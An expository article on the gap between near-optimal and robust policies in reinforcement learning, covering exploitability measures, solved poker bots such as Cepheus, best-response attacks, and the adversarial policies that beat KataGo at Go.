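# Near-Optimal Policies and Exploitable Weaknesses: The Gap Between Optimal Play and Robust Play

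## What a policy is, how it is trained and what an adversary can do

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from trial and reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A policy is *near-optimal* if its score is within a small margin of the best achievable score, and *robust* if it keeps an acceptable result under every attack in a stated class. Near-optimality does not seem to guarantee robustness, even though an agent that makes almost no mistakes might be expected to leave an opponent almost nothing to exploit. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. They won more than 97% of their games against it, but lost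 to human amateurs.

How far the expectation fails depends on what "optimal" means, on how the policy came about and on what the attacker may do.

### Policies, rewards and zero-sum games

The usual formal setting is a two-player *Markov game*. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state once the players have acted, and a reward function for each player, which returns a number. Each player tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over the game, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for a little less. In board games the reward typically arrives only at the end, for instance +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

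A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as in Go and chess. Driving is not zero-sum, because two drivers both gain by avoiding a crash. Gleave and colleagues study only zero-sum games because, they note, even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. This applies to groups of any shape, including one that forms a ring around other stones. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Most computer rule sets also include a *superko* rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

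Two passes in a row end the game. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* gives ten rules, which are the standard for computer play. Under these rules, a player's score is the number of points the player's stones occupy plus the number of empty points surrounded only by that player's stones. White usually receives a fixed bonus, the *komi*, for moving second, and a half point in the komi prevents ties.

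Human players stop earlier than this scoring method is designed for. They pass once both can see how the remaining fights would go, agree on which stones are "dead" (still on the board but beyond rescue), and remove those before counting. Automatic scoring leaves dead stones on the board. A dead stone inside enemy territory still earns its owner a point, and the empty region around it counts for neither player because it now borders both colours. So a player who passes too early can lose a game that any human referee would have awarded them.

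KataGo's version of the rules makes one exception to this. It defines a group as *pass-alive* if the opponent could not capture it with any number of consecutive moves. In the matches that Wang and colleagues ran, enemy stones inside pass-alive areas were removed before scoring, but those in territory that was safe only against sensible play were not.

### How a Go program chooses a move

Game programs have long paired a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores each position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Minimax, the older kind of search, tries every move because one that looks harmless may lead to a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples moves and deliberately leaves some out. It worked much better in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and beat Lee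 Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one in March 2016.

KataGo has the same general build. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The *policy network* (strictly one branch, or "head", of a single network) gives a probability to each possible next move, and the *value network* estimates the chance of winning. Tree search then builds on both. It starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down the tree of possible continuations. At each position it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives as

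$$V(c) + 1.1 \, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already searched beyond that move, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of earlier walks that went through it. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy network but that few walks have gone through. When a walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages. After the last walk, the program plays, roughly speaking, the move that the most walks went through.

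A move to which the policy network gives a tiny probability therefore receives few or no walks unless the search is very long. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it still relies on the network's probabilities to choose which moves to explore.

The amount of search per move is measured in *visits*, which include search carried over from earlier turns. In an example from KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the program searched 200 positions on its last turn and 50 of them are still relevant after the opponent's reply, so a limit of 200 visits allows 150 new positions. At a single visit, the program does not look ahead and plays straight from its policy network.

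Some figures give a sense of scale:

| Visits per move | What the number corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | no look-ahead; for the strongest 2022 network, about the level of a top-100 European player, by Wang and colleagues' estimate |
| 64 | the threshold for superhuman play by a late-2023 network |
| 500 | the limit in KataGo's sample settings file |
| 10,000,000 | over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware |

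The threshold of 64 comes from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). KataGo's lead over humans was still large in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 that month (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with that start. The match shows that KataGo's play is not perfect, but it is not an example of an attack, since Shin won by playing Go very well.

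### Self-play and the training distribution

These programs learn by *self-play*, that is, from games against themselves or their own recent versions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which KataGo's training builds. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are close to noise. Tree search picks the moves for both sides. When a game ends, the rules give an outcome $z$, and training adjusts the network to reduce

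$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first part pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution over moves that the search arrived at. Search usually plays better than the bare network, so imitating it improves the network, and a better network then guides a better search. With no human games to learn from, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, on thousands of specialised chips.

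KataGo's original main run took 19 days on up to 28 GPUs. By Wu's count, it produced 4.2 million games and about 241 million training samples. Later networks trained for far longer.

The *training distribution* is the set of situations an agent meets in training and how often it meets each. In self-play, this distribution comes from the agent's own games. It shifts as the policy changes, because an improving player stops reaching some positions and starts reaching others. KataGo trained on a moving window of recent samples, which grew from 250,000 at first to about 22 million by the end of the run. Wu deliberately added variety to the training data. In the searches that supplied it, random noise made up a quarter of the move probabilities at the current position. The komi and several other rules also varied from game to game, and some games were played on smaller boards.

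Even so, 241 million samples are a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{172}$ possible states of Go. The network has to generalise to positions it has not met, and average results against ordinary opponents suggest that it does so extremely well. The rules, at least, were not new to KataGo in the attacks by Wang and colleagues, who chose a rule set at least as common in its training as any other. KataGo's developer estimated that this rule set made up a few percent of the training data, or 10 to 20% counting close variants that differ in details such as self-capture and the handling of repeated positions.

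### What an adversary may know and do

An *adversary* is an opponent trained or chosen to make one particular agent, the *victim*, fail. Adversaries have similar powers in most experiments on games.

The adversary can only play legal moves. In Go, it can place stones or pass, like any player, but it cannot alter the victim's view of the board or choose the victim's moves. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the victim's moves could simply make it resign. Attackers who can alter what an agent sees are the subject of a separate line of research with different theorems.

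The adversary can also query a copy of the victim. Gleave and colleagues, who attacked simulated humanoid robots, allowed *black-box* access, in which the adversary could observe the victim's actions without limit but could not see the network's internals. The Go experiments allowed somewhat more, *gray-box* access, in which the adversary could feed any position to the victim's network and read the move probabilities and value estimate, but not the network's parameters. This is a modest assumption for an open-source program such as KataGo, which anyone can download.

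The assumption that does the most work is that the victim does not change. It goes on playing the same policy while the adversary trains against it for as long as the attacker's budget allows. Mathematically this turns a contest between two players into a problem for one. If the victim's policy is $\pi_\nu$ and the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$, then the next state follows

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

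so the victim becomes part of the environment, like gravity, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a policy that scores well in it. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to safety-critical systems, where engineers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Researchers also use the same set-up purely as a measuring device. In *GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play methods, the test of a policy's robustness in games such as Connect Four and Othello is the win rate of a freshly trained opponent against a frozen copy.

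Not every win under these conditions counts as a successful attack. Someone could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go player, but that would reveal no particular weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing the adversary needed, and looked for adversaries that beat the victim but lose to players the victim beats. An *adversarial policy* is one that wins through legal moves aimed at one victim's weaknesses, without being strong in general.

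### Three meanings of "optimal"

The meanings can differ widely even in rock-paper-scissors. In this example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an agent trains against opponents who play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

Always playing paper is optimal on the training distribution, since it averages +0.25 against these opponents and no other policy does better. But it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

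A policy that is "best against every opponent" has the best guaranteed average score, since no policy scores highest against each opponent separately. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third averages 0 against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more. In Go with superko and a half-point komi, one colour can in principle force a win, so a policy that was optimal in this sense would never lose with that colour. Go is too complex for anyone to find such a policy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that KataGo must have weak spots, which could still be easy or hard to find.

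In game theory, a best response is the policy that does best against a particular opponent. Against a player who always throws scissors, it is to always throw rock. An adversary tries to learn a best response to its victim, but agents can also aim for one without any hostile purpose. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains partly against deliberately flawed opponents so that it can win more from weak players. In handicap games, KataGo by default plays on the assumption that it is stronger than its opponent.

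"Near-optimal" is ambiguous in the same way. A policy can have almost the best possible average in training and still have the worst possible guarantee, as the paper-only player does, so the term means little unless the writer specifies which opponents or situations it refers to.

One reason to expect stronger policies to be harder to exploit is that self-play already trains a policy against an opponent that punishes mistakes. Weaknesses that are easy to find should therefore come up during training and be corrected. Idealised versions of self-play also converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy. According to *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), a victim playing such a policy would not be exploitable.

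The opposing argument is that a high average score reflects the situations that came up often, while an adversary can choose which situations come up. Self-play against a single opponent with the same habits may never reach the positions where the policy fails, and the policy can play disastrously there with almost no effect on its average score.

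## Exploitability: measuring the worst an opponent can do to a policy

*Exploitability* is game theory's standard measure of how badly a policy can fail when the opponent chooses the situations. It is the gap between the best result any policy can guarantee and the result this policy gets against its worst possible opponent. Computers can calculate it exactly in small games, and researchers have used it to find weaknesses in poker programs that looked close to perfect in competition. It is nearly useless in chess and Go, so researchers there rely on other signs that a win is an exploit.

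### Definitions

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's average score when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$. Player 2's average score is $u_2 = -u_1$. These definitions follow *Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, with small changes of notation.

Let $b(\pi_1)$ be a best response to $\pi_1$ by player 2. The *game value* for player 1 is

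$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

In the first expression, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 then picks the most damaging reply. In the second, player 2 commits first. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the two are equal. A player with the right policy therefore loses nothing by revealing it, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the policy's random choices. Player 2's value is $v_2 = -v_1$.

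At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. At an *$\epsilon$-equilibrium*, neither can gain more than $\epsilon$ that way. The exploitability of a single policy for player 1 is

$$e_1(\pi_1) = v_1 - u_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))$$

This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy guarantees the game value.

Since the game value is usually unknown, researchers often measure a pair of policies instead, one for each seat. *NashConv* adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a zero-sum game the players' current scores cancel out of the sum, and so do the two game values, which leaves

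$$\text{NashConv}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = u_1(b(\pi_2), \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) = e_1(\pi_1) + e_2(\pi_2)$$

The exploitability of the pair is half of this, the average over the two seats. Some papers report NashConv and others report exploitability, so figures for the same policy can differ by a factor of two.

### What low exploitability guarantees

Suppose player 1's policy has exploitability of at most $\epsilon$. No opponent can do more damage than a best response, so for every policy $\pi_2$

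$$u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ge v_1 - \epsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2) \le v_2 + \epsilon$$

This bound holds against any opponent that plays by the rules, including one with a perfect copy of the policy and unlimited computing power. It limits only the average result, so a player can still lose a lot in one unlucky game. If $\epsilon$ is the average over two seats, the shortfall in one seat can be as large as $2\epsilon$.

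The guarantee does not hold with three players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. "Everyone always shows heads" is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 2. But if the second and third players both switch to tails, the first player loses 2 every round without having changed anything. This can happen without the other two conspiring, since "everyone always shows tails" is also an equilibrium and they may be used to playing it.

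With two players, the guarantee fails when the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, an opponent can gain only at the player's expense, so a cap on the opponent's gain also caps the player's loss. In other games, an opponent can harm the player without gaining anything. For example, if everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, so the arrangement is an equilibrium with nothing to exploit, but a driver who switches anyway can still cause a crash.

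### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Always playing paper earns $r - s$ per game against it, always playing scissors earns $p - r$, and always playing rock earns $s - p$. A mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The game value is 0, so the policy's exploitability is $\max(r - s,\; p - r,\; s - p)$.

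A player who throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each loses an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game to an opponent who always plays paper. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.1 per game.

| Policy | Average against a uniformly random opponent | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | anything | 0 |
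| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | 0 | always paper | 0.1 |
| Always rock | 0 | always paper | 1 |

All three policies get the same result against the uniformly random player, and no policy does better. "Always rock" is therefore optimal against that opponent, even though it is as exploitable as a policy in this game can be. A tournament in which each policy plays only this equilibrium opponent would rank all three equal.

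### Exact results in poker

The same thing happens in games that people play for money. *Heads-up limit hold'em*, a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes, has about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ points at which a player must make a decision. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, announced that they had essentially solved it. Their extended version of the article (2017), published under the same title, describes their policy, Cepheus, and its matches against older programs.

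They computed Cepheus with a variant of *counterfactual regret minimisation*. Two players start with arbitrary policies and repeatedly play each other over the whole game tree. At every decision point, the algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the player's actual policy. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. The variant, CFR+, never lets a total fall below zero, so the player can return to an action that has long done badly as soon as it does better than the current policy. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

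Bowling and colleagues then calculated the best response to Cepheus. Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. To decide whether this was small enough, they imagined a person who plays the best response without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even after all those hands, an average loss of about 1 mbb per hand could be too small to distinguish from luck, and Cepheus's exploitability is just under that threshold.

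The calculation also bounds the game's value for the dealer. Cepheus averages at least 87.7 mbb per hand as dealer against any opponent, and in the other seat it holds any dealer to an average of at most 89.7. The difference between these bounds is NashConv, about twice 0.986.

The older programs had been the leaders of their day. Polaris 2008, for example, narrowly won a match against professional players.

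| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to a best response (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than the previous year's version, though the difference is close to the margin of error. Its exploitability was about two thirds higher. Its developers had solved a simplified form of the game in separate fragments, which let them represent the game in finer detail but removed any guarantee about the worst case. Head-to-head results are also noisy. Bowling and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-hand match has a 95% confidence interval of 31 mbb, which is wider than the gap between Cepheus and any program in the table.

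Researchers still use smaller poker games as tests. *Leduc poker* has six cards and two rounds of betting, so a policy's exploitability takes little time to compute. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, report an exploitability of 2.3736 for a player who chooses among the legal actions at random, which matches earlier calculations. They also trained two widely used reinforcement learning methods by self-play on 10 million samples each. In three-card Kuhn poker, both methods beat random play by a fair margin, but their exploitability tended to oscillate. Adding a second network that imitates the agent's average past play improved the results, but the agents still fell short of optimal play in Leduc poker, which older methods can solve exactly.

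### Lower bounds for larger games

If players may bet any amount, heads-up hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, and nobody can compute an exact best response. But if any legal opponent beats a policy by some amount, the policy is exploitable by at least that amount. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple opponent of this kind, called *local best response*.

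The method needs access to the program's probability of taking each action with each possible hand. There are 1,326 possible private hands, and the method starts by giving equal probability to every hand that does not contain one of its own cards. Each time the program acts, the method updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so they reflect exactly what the program's betting reveals about its hand.

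The method then compares its own options by looking one action ahead and supposing that nobody bets again. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ the chance of winning if the hand is played out. Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth $wP - (1-w)c$. A raise of $a$ is worth

$$fP + (1-f)\,\big[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,\big]$$

where $f$ is the chance that the program folds at once and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands with which it would not fold. The method picks the option with the highest value.

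Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that came second and third in 2016. In matches among themselves, that year's top three had finished within 24 mbb per hand of each other. Against local best response, every program tested lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand, over four times the 750 lost by a player who folds every hand.

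Most of the loss seems to come from *card abstraction*, which treats similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve. The programs lost heavily even against bet sizes that their simplified games almost always included. The least exploitable program, Act1, had lost to one of the others, Slumbot, in the competition.

A lower bound can be far below the true exploitability, so a good result against one attacker is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Local best response bets as soon as the odds look good, when waiting would often win more. Against Slumbot it won 763 mbb per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes from the start, and 3,763 when Lisý and Bowling didn't let it bet until the third betting round. It also failed against a fifth program, which distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Using those same bet sizes, local best response lost 536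 mbb per hand to that program, while an exact best response wins 90. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2,403.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rule of thumb with learning. In their *approximate best response* method, the attacker trains a neural network to evaluate positions against one fixed opponent and combines it with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the opponent's policy to predict replies. In small games, the method found at least 95% of the exact value against most of the policies they tried. It also works outside poker, including against AlphaZero at Go. In no-limit hold'em, it beat a reconstruction of Slumbot by 1,259 mbb per hand. That is more than local best response won without restrictions, but only about a third of what local best response won when it had to wait, so hand-tuning by people who know the game can still find far more than a general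 method does.

### Why exploitability says little in chess and Go

In poker, the cards are random and the stakes vary, so a policy's exploitability, its average loss to its worst opponent, can be anything from almost nothing to several big blinds. Chess and Go have no chance or hidden information, and a game ends in a win, a loss or perhaps a draw. An opponent playing a best response knows every reply a fixed player will give, so if even one sequence of moves beats that player, the opponent can play it every time.

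One forced loss is therefore enough to give a player the worst possible score. A chess champion with a single such weakness is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns on the first move. A player who randomizes moves may score slightly better, because a best-responding opponent cannot be sure of reaching the position it wants. But no one expects any existing program to play all of Go perfectly, so almost every Go player, strong or weak, would have an exact exploitability at or near the maximum.

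Exploitability also does not measure how hard the best response is to find. This is a problem even in Leduc poker, where Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with one from seven rounds of CFR+. The two policies have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but an attacker learned to beat the folding policy much more easily than the CFR+ policy.

### What counts as an exploit

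In Go, researchers have therefore turned to questions that exploitability leaves out. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness.

*Training-compute robustness* at level $p$ is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the policy in at least a fraction $1-p$ of games, while using no more compute per move than the policy does. At the 50% level it cannot exceed the compute used to train the policy, because a second copy trained the same way would win half the games. An attacker who can read the network's parameters can copy the policy and reach 50% without any training. The measure is therefore informative only if the attacker does not have the parameters, and it is most useful as a fraction of the policy's training compute.

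Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment can give only an upper bound on the resources an attack needs. Similarly, in poker, each attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. Both kinds of experiment can make a policy look safer than it is, so they can prove that it is weak but not that it is safe.

*Human robustness* concerns the kind of mistake a program makes. Suppose an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if this person, without hindsight, could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moments because the person can't be expected to foresee where the program will go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already beyond rescue,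 which wastes moves but happens to remove stones that an adversary could use later, and they would lose this protection as they improved.

The third definition, *inference-compute robustness*, is the rate at which a policy's results against an adversary improve as the policy searches longer. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measure how quickly the policy improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the policy has trouble correcting the mistake the adversary exploits by searching longer. Tseng and colleagues call this definition the most speculative of the three.

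None of these quite separates an exploit from better play. To do that, Wang and colleagues rely on the sign mentioned earlier, that the adversary beats the victim but loses to players the victim beats. This is *non-transitivity*, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a difference in general strength cannot produce it.

Non-transitivity is good evidence of an exploit, but an exploit can exist without it. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo with the adversary's strategy. These experts also beat the amateurs, so there is no cycle, even though they exploit the same weakness. The cycle is clear in Wang and colleagues' experiments because their adversary was good at almost nothing else.

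### Cooperative games and sabotage

In a cooperative game, where both players receive the same reward, the search for a worst-case partner goes wrong in a different way, because the most damaging partner usually refuses to help or wrecks the task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this *self-sabotage* in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, because the adversary also destroys its own reward.

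The paper illustrates this with a small game in which the victim chooses A or B and the partner has several actions. One action, E, gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward always plays E, and the victim learns nothing from this because no change to its policy would help. Another action, D, is the partner's best reply to B but goes badly with A. If the victim always plays A, an adversary that plays D reveals a real weakness, because the victim could fix it by playing B more often.

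Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be *rational*, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could play. For a victim $\pi_V$, the adversary's problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi_A} U_V(\pi_V, \pi_A) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_A \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

where $U_V$ is the victim's average reward and $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. This rules out E and allows D. If the victim also learns, it ends up choosing A and B half the time each, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 with any rational partner. In zero-sum games the requirement changes nothing. There, the policy that hurts the victim most is also the one that earns the adversary most, so it is already a best response to the victim.

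This condition is difficult to impose directly on a neural network. The training method *Rational Policy Gradient* gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to maximise its own reward, mostly in games with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play to steer the adversary's learning towards policies that do badly with the victim. To do this, it calculates how a change in its own behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step. The manipulator is no longer needed after training.

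In theory, the requirement can still allow sabotage. If some possible partner would make the task hopeless whatever the adversary did, then every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to that partner. The training method probably reduces this problem, because the adversary spends a small part of its training cooperating normally with the victim, which gives it some incentive not to wreck the game. Lauffer and colleagues include this cooperation for a different reason, so that the victim isn't a completely unfamiliar partner when they test the adversary with it.

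## The argument that a strong policy leaves an attacker little to learn from

To exploit a policy, an opponent first has to find something wrong with it. This ought to get harder as the policy improves, and for a very strong policy it might be too hard to be worth trying. The argument has four premises:

1. An opponent can exploit a policy only if the policy makes mistakes.
2. A near-optimal policy makes few mistakes.
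3. Training has already found and removed the mistakes that are easy to find.
4. An attacker that never wins gets no signal about how to improve, so it will not find the rest.

Even if all four are true, they show only that weaknesses are hard to find, not that none exist. How hard depends on the attacker's methods and budget, which can improve while the policy stays the same. Showing that a policy has no serious weakness would require calculating an exact best response to it, which nobody can do for Go. Wang and colleagues still took the argument seriously, and chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

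### Every exploit needs a mistake

In a game without chance or hidden information, each position $s$ has a value $V(s)$, the result player 1 gets if both sides play perfectly from there. A mistake is a move that makes this value worse for the player who chose it. If player 1 makes no mistakes, $V$ stays the same on player 1's turns. On the opponent's turns, $V$ stays the same or rises, because it is already based on the opponent's best move. Player 1 therefore finishes with at least the value of the starting position.

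Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so a player who loses from a theoretically won position must have made a move that turned the win into a loss. A player who starts with the losing colour could lose without making a mistake, but only against an opponent who never makes such a move, and the adversaries that beat KataGo play far too badly to manage that.

In games with hidden information, a player's mistake may lie in how often they make each move rather than in any single move. A rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock 40% of the time throws it too often, though no individual throw is bad. A poker program can likewise lose steadily while taking only actions that a perfect player would sometimes take, so someone who searches its games for blunders may find none.

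With this broader meaning of "mistake", the premise is true, but it is a weak one, since a single mistake can be enough.

### Few mistakes in ordinary games

A strong program makes few mistakes in the games it usually plays, but a serious fault can survive in positions that rarely arise. David Wu, KataGo's developer, explained how in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that form a ring. Wu estimated that such groups, when not already safe for other reasons, occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A method of reading them correctly would have used more of the network's capacity and been harder to learn, so at that frequency it presumably was not worth learning.

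Suppose a program plays opponents of equal strength and loses every game in which such a group appears. It would have lost about half of those games anyway, so its overall win rate drops from 50% to 49.95% at worst. Detecting that drop by counting wins would take around four million games, about as many as KataGo played in its original training run.

Strong programs can also make mistakes in positions very close to those they normally reach. *Are AlphaZero-like agents robust to adversarial perturbations?* describes a search for positions in which adding one or two meaningless stones leads a Go program to play a move that even amateurs would recognise as bad. The method succeeded on 58% of a set of self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. According to Wang and colleagues, though, attacks of this kind worked on KataGo only when it searched with fewer than 50 visits, and the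 altered positions imply that KataGo had itself just chosen a poor move. An opponent may therefore be unable to get a strong program into such positions.

### What training has already removed

Wang and colleagues accept this premise for self-play. Developers have also removed other weaknesses by hand. In the same LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack mentioned two that many Go programs once shared. One involved ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the other involved a complicated opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Both now have targeted countermeasures, and neither gives consistent wins against top programs. For example, KataGo's network receives a precomputed map of the stones that a ladder could capture.

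Human players had also had years to find weaknesses in KataGo. It came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it since then as a sparring partner and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses before they found them in 2022. But of their two attacks, the one that used less computing needed only 0.13% of what went into training KataGo.

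Self-play and human experts both spend most of their time on positions that good players reach, so they can have trouble finding weaknesses that a program trained to look for them can find with little compute. Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random parameters, partly to encourage it to explore other positions. The premise is probably right about weaknesses that ordinary strong play would expose, but it does not extend to others.

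### An attacker that never wins

The missing-signal problem comes from the way reinforcement learning works. Many methods adjust a policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi\big]$$

where $R$ is the result of a game, $b$ is roughly the average result so far, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the network's parameters that would make the moves just played more likely. Moves from better-than-average games become more common. If the attacker loses every game, $R$ and $b$ are both −1, their difference is zero, and nothing changes.

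An attacker trained like AlphaZero has the same problem. Its value network learns to rate every position as lost, so search can't distinguish good moves from bad ones and mostly follows the policy network's initial probabilities. Training the policy network to imitate that search then doesn't improve it.

Occasional wins help an attacker learn only if they are not too rare. If the attacker's chance of winning a game is $p$, it needs $1/p$ games on average to get its first win. If that chance is one in a million, a training run as long as KataGo's original one would contain about four wins, and most of the moves in those four games would not have affected the result.

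A strong policy can leave an attacker little to learn from, but how much of an obstacle this is depends on the attacker's skill at the start. A beginner loses every game against a flawless victim, but also against one with a disastrous weakness that the beginner never reaches, so the losses alone can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Attacks on AlphaZero at chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues tested their approximate best response method on AlphaZero, and the results give some support to both sides. In chess, which only their preprint covers, the attacker learned to beat an early checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) but failed against later ones. They attributed this failure to the attacker almost never winning, which left it nothing to learn from.

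This fits the argument, but even the later checkpoints were still modest chess players, so near-optimal play can't explain their resistance. Their resistance shows only that a victim may be too strong for a particular attacker long before it is strong by any other standard. The attacker also struggled with chess in general. Timbers and colleagues report that the method achieved 90% of the best possible result against a randomly moving opponent in chess, compared with 100% in Go.

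The attacks succeeded in Go, though in the preprint the attacker took longer to learn the more the victim searched. The version published in 2022 compares two AlphaZero agents with different value networks. One was trained to predict the final result of each game, as in the original design, and the other to predict its own estimate of the position 25 steps later. Each victim used 800 simulations per move, or roughly 800 visits. To save time, the attacker's search predicted the victim's replies from the victim's policy network alone, so it prepared for a weaker opponent than the one it faced.

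By the end of training, the attacker won about 20% of its games against the agent trained on final results and about 40% against the other agent. But the agent trained on final results won only 23.25% of the games when the two agents played each other, so the stronger player was easier to exploit. This is a single comparison, and the attacker's win rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, so a better attacker might reverse the order. Still, Timbers and colleagues point out that a developer who chose between the two agents by head-to-head results would have picked the more vulnerable one.

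They then trained the attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The published text gives a result of around 90% without specifying the amount of search. Wang and colleagues read the accompanying graph as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. On their reading, the gain at full search is smaller, but changing only the attacker's training still took it from losing most of its games against the same victim to winning most of them.

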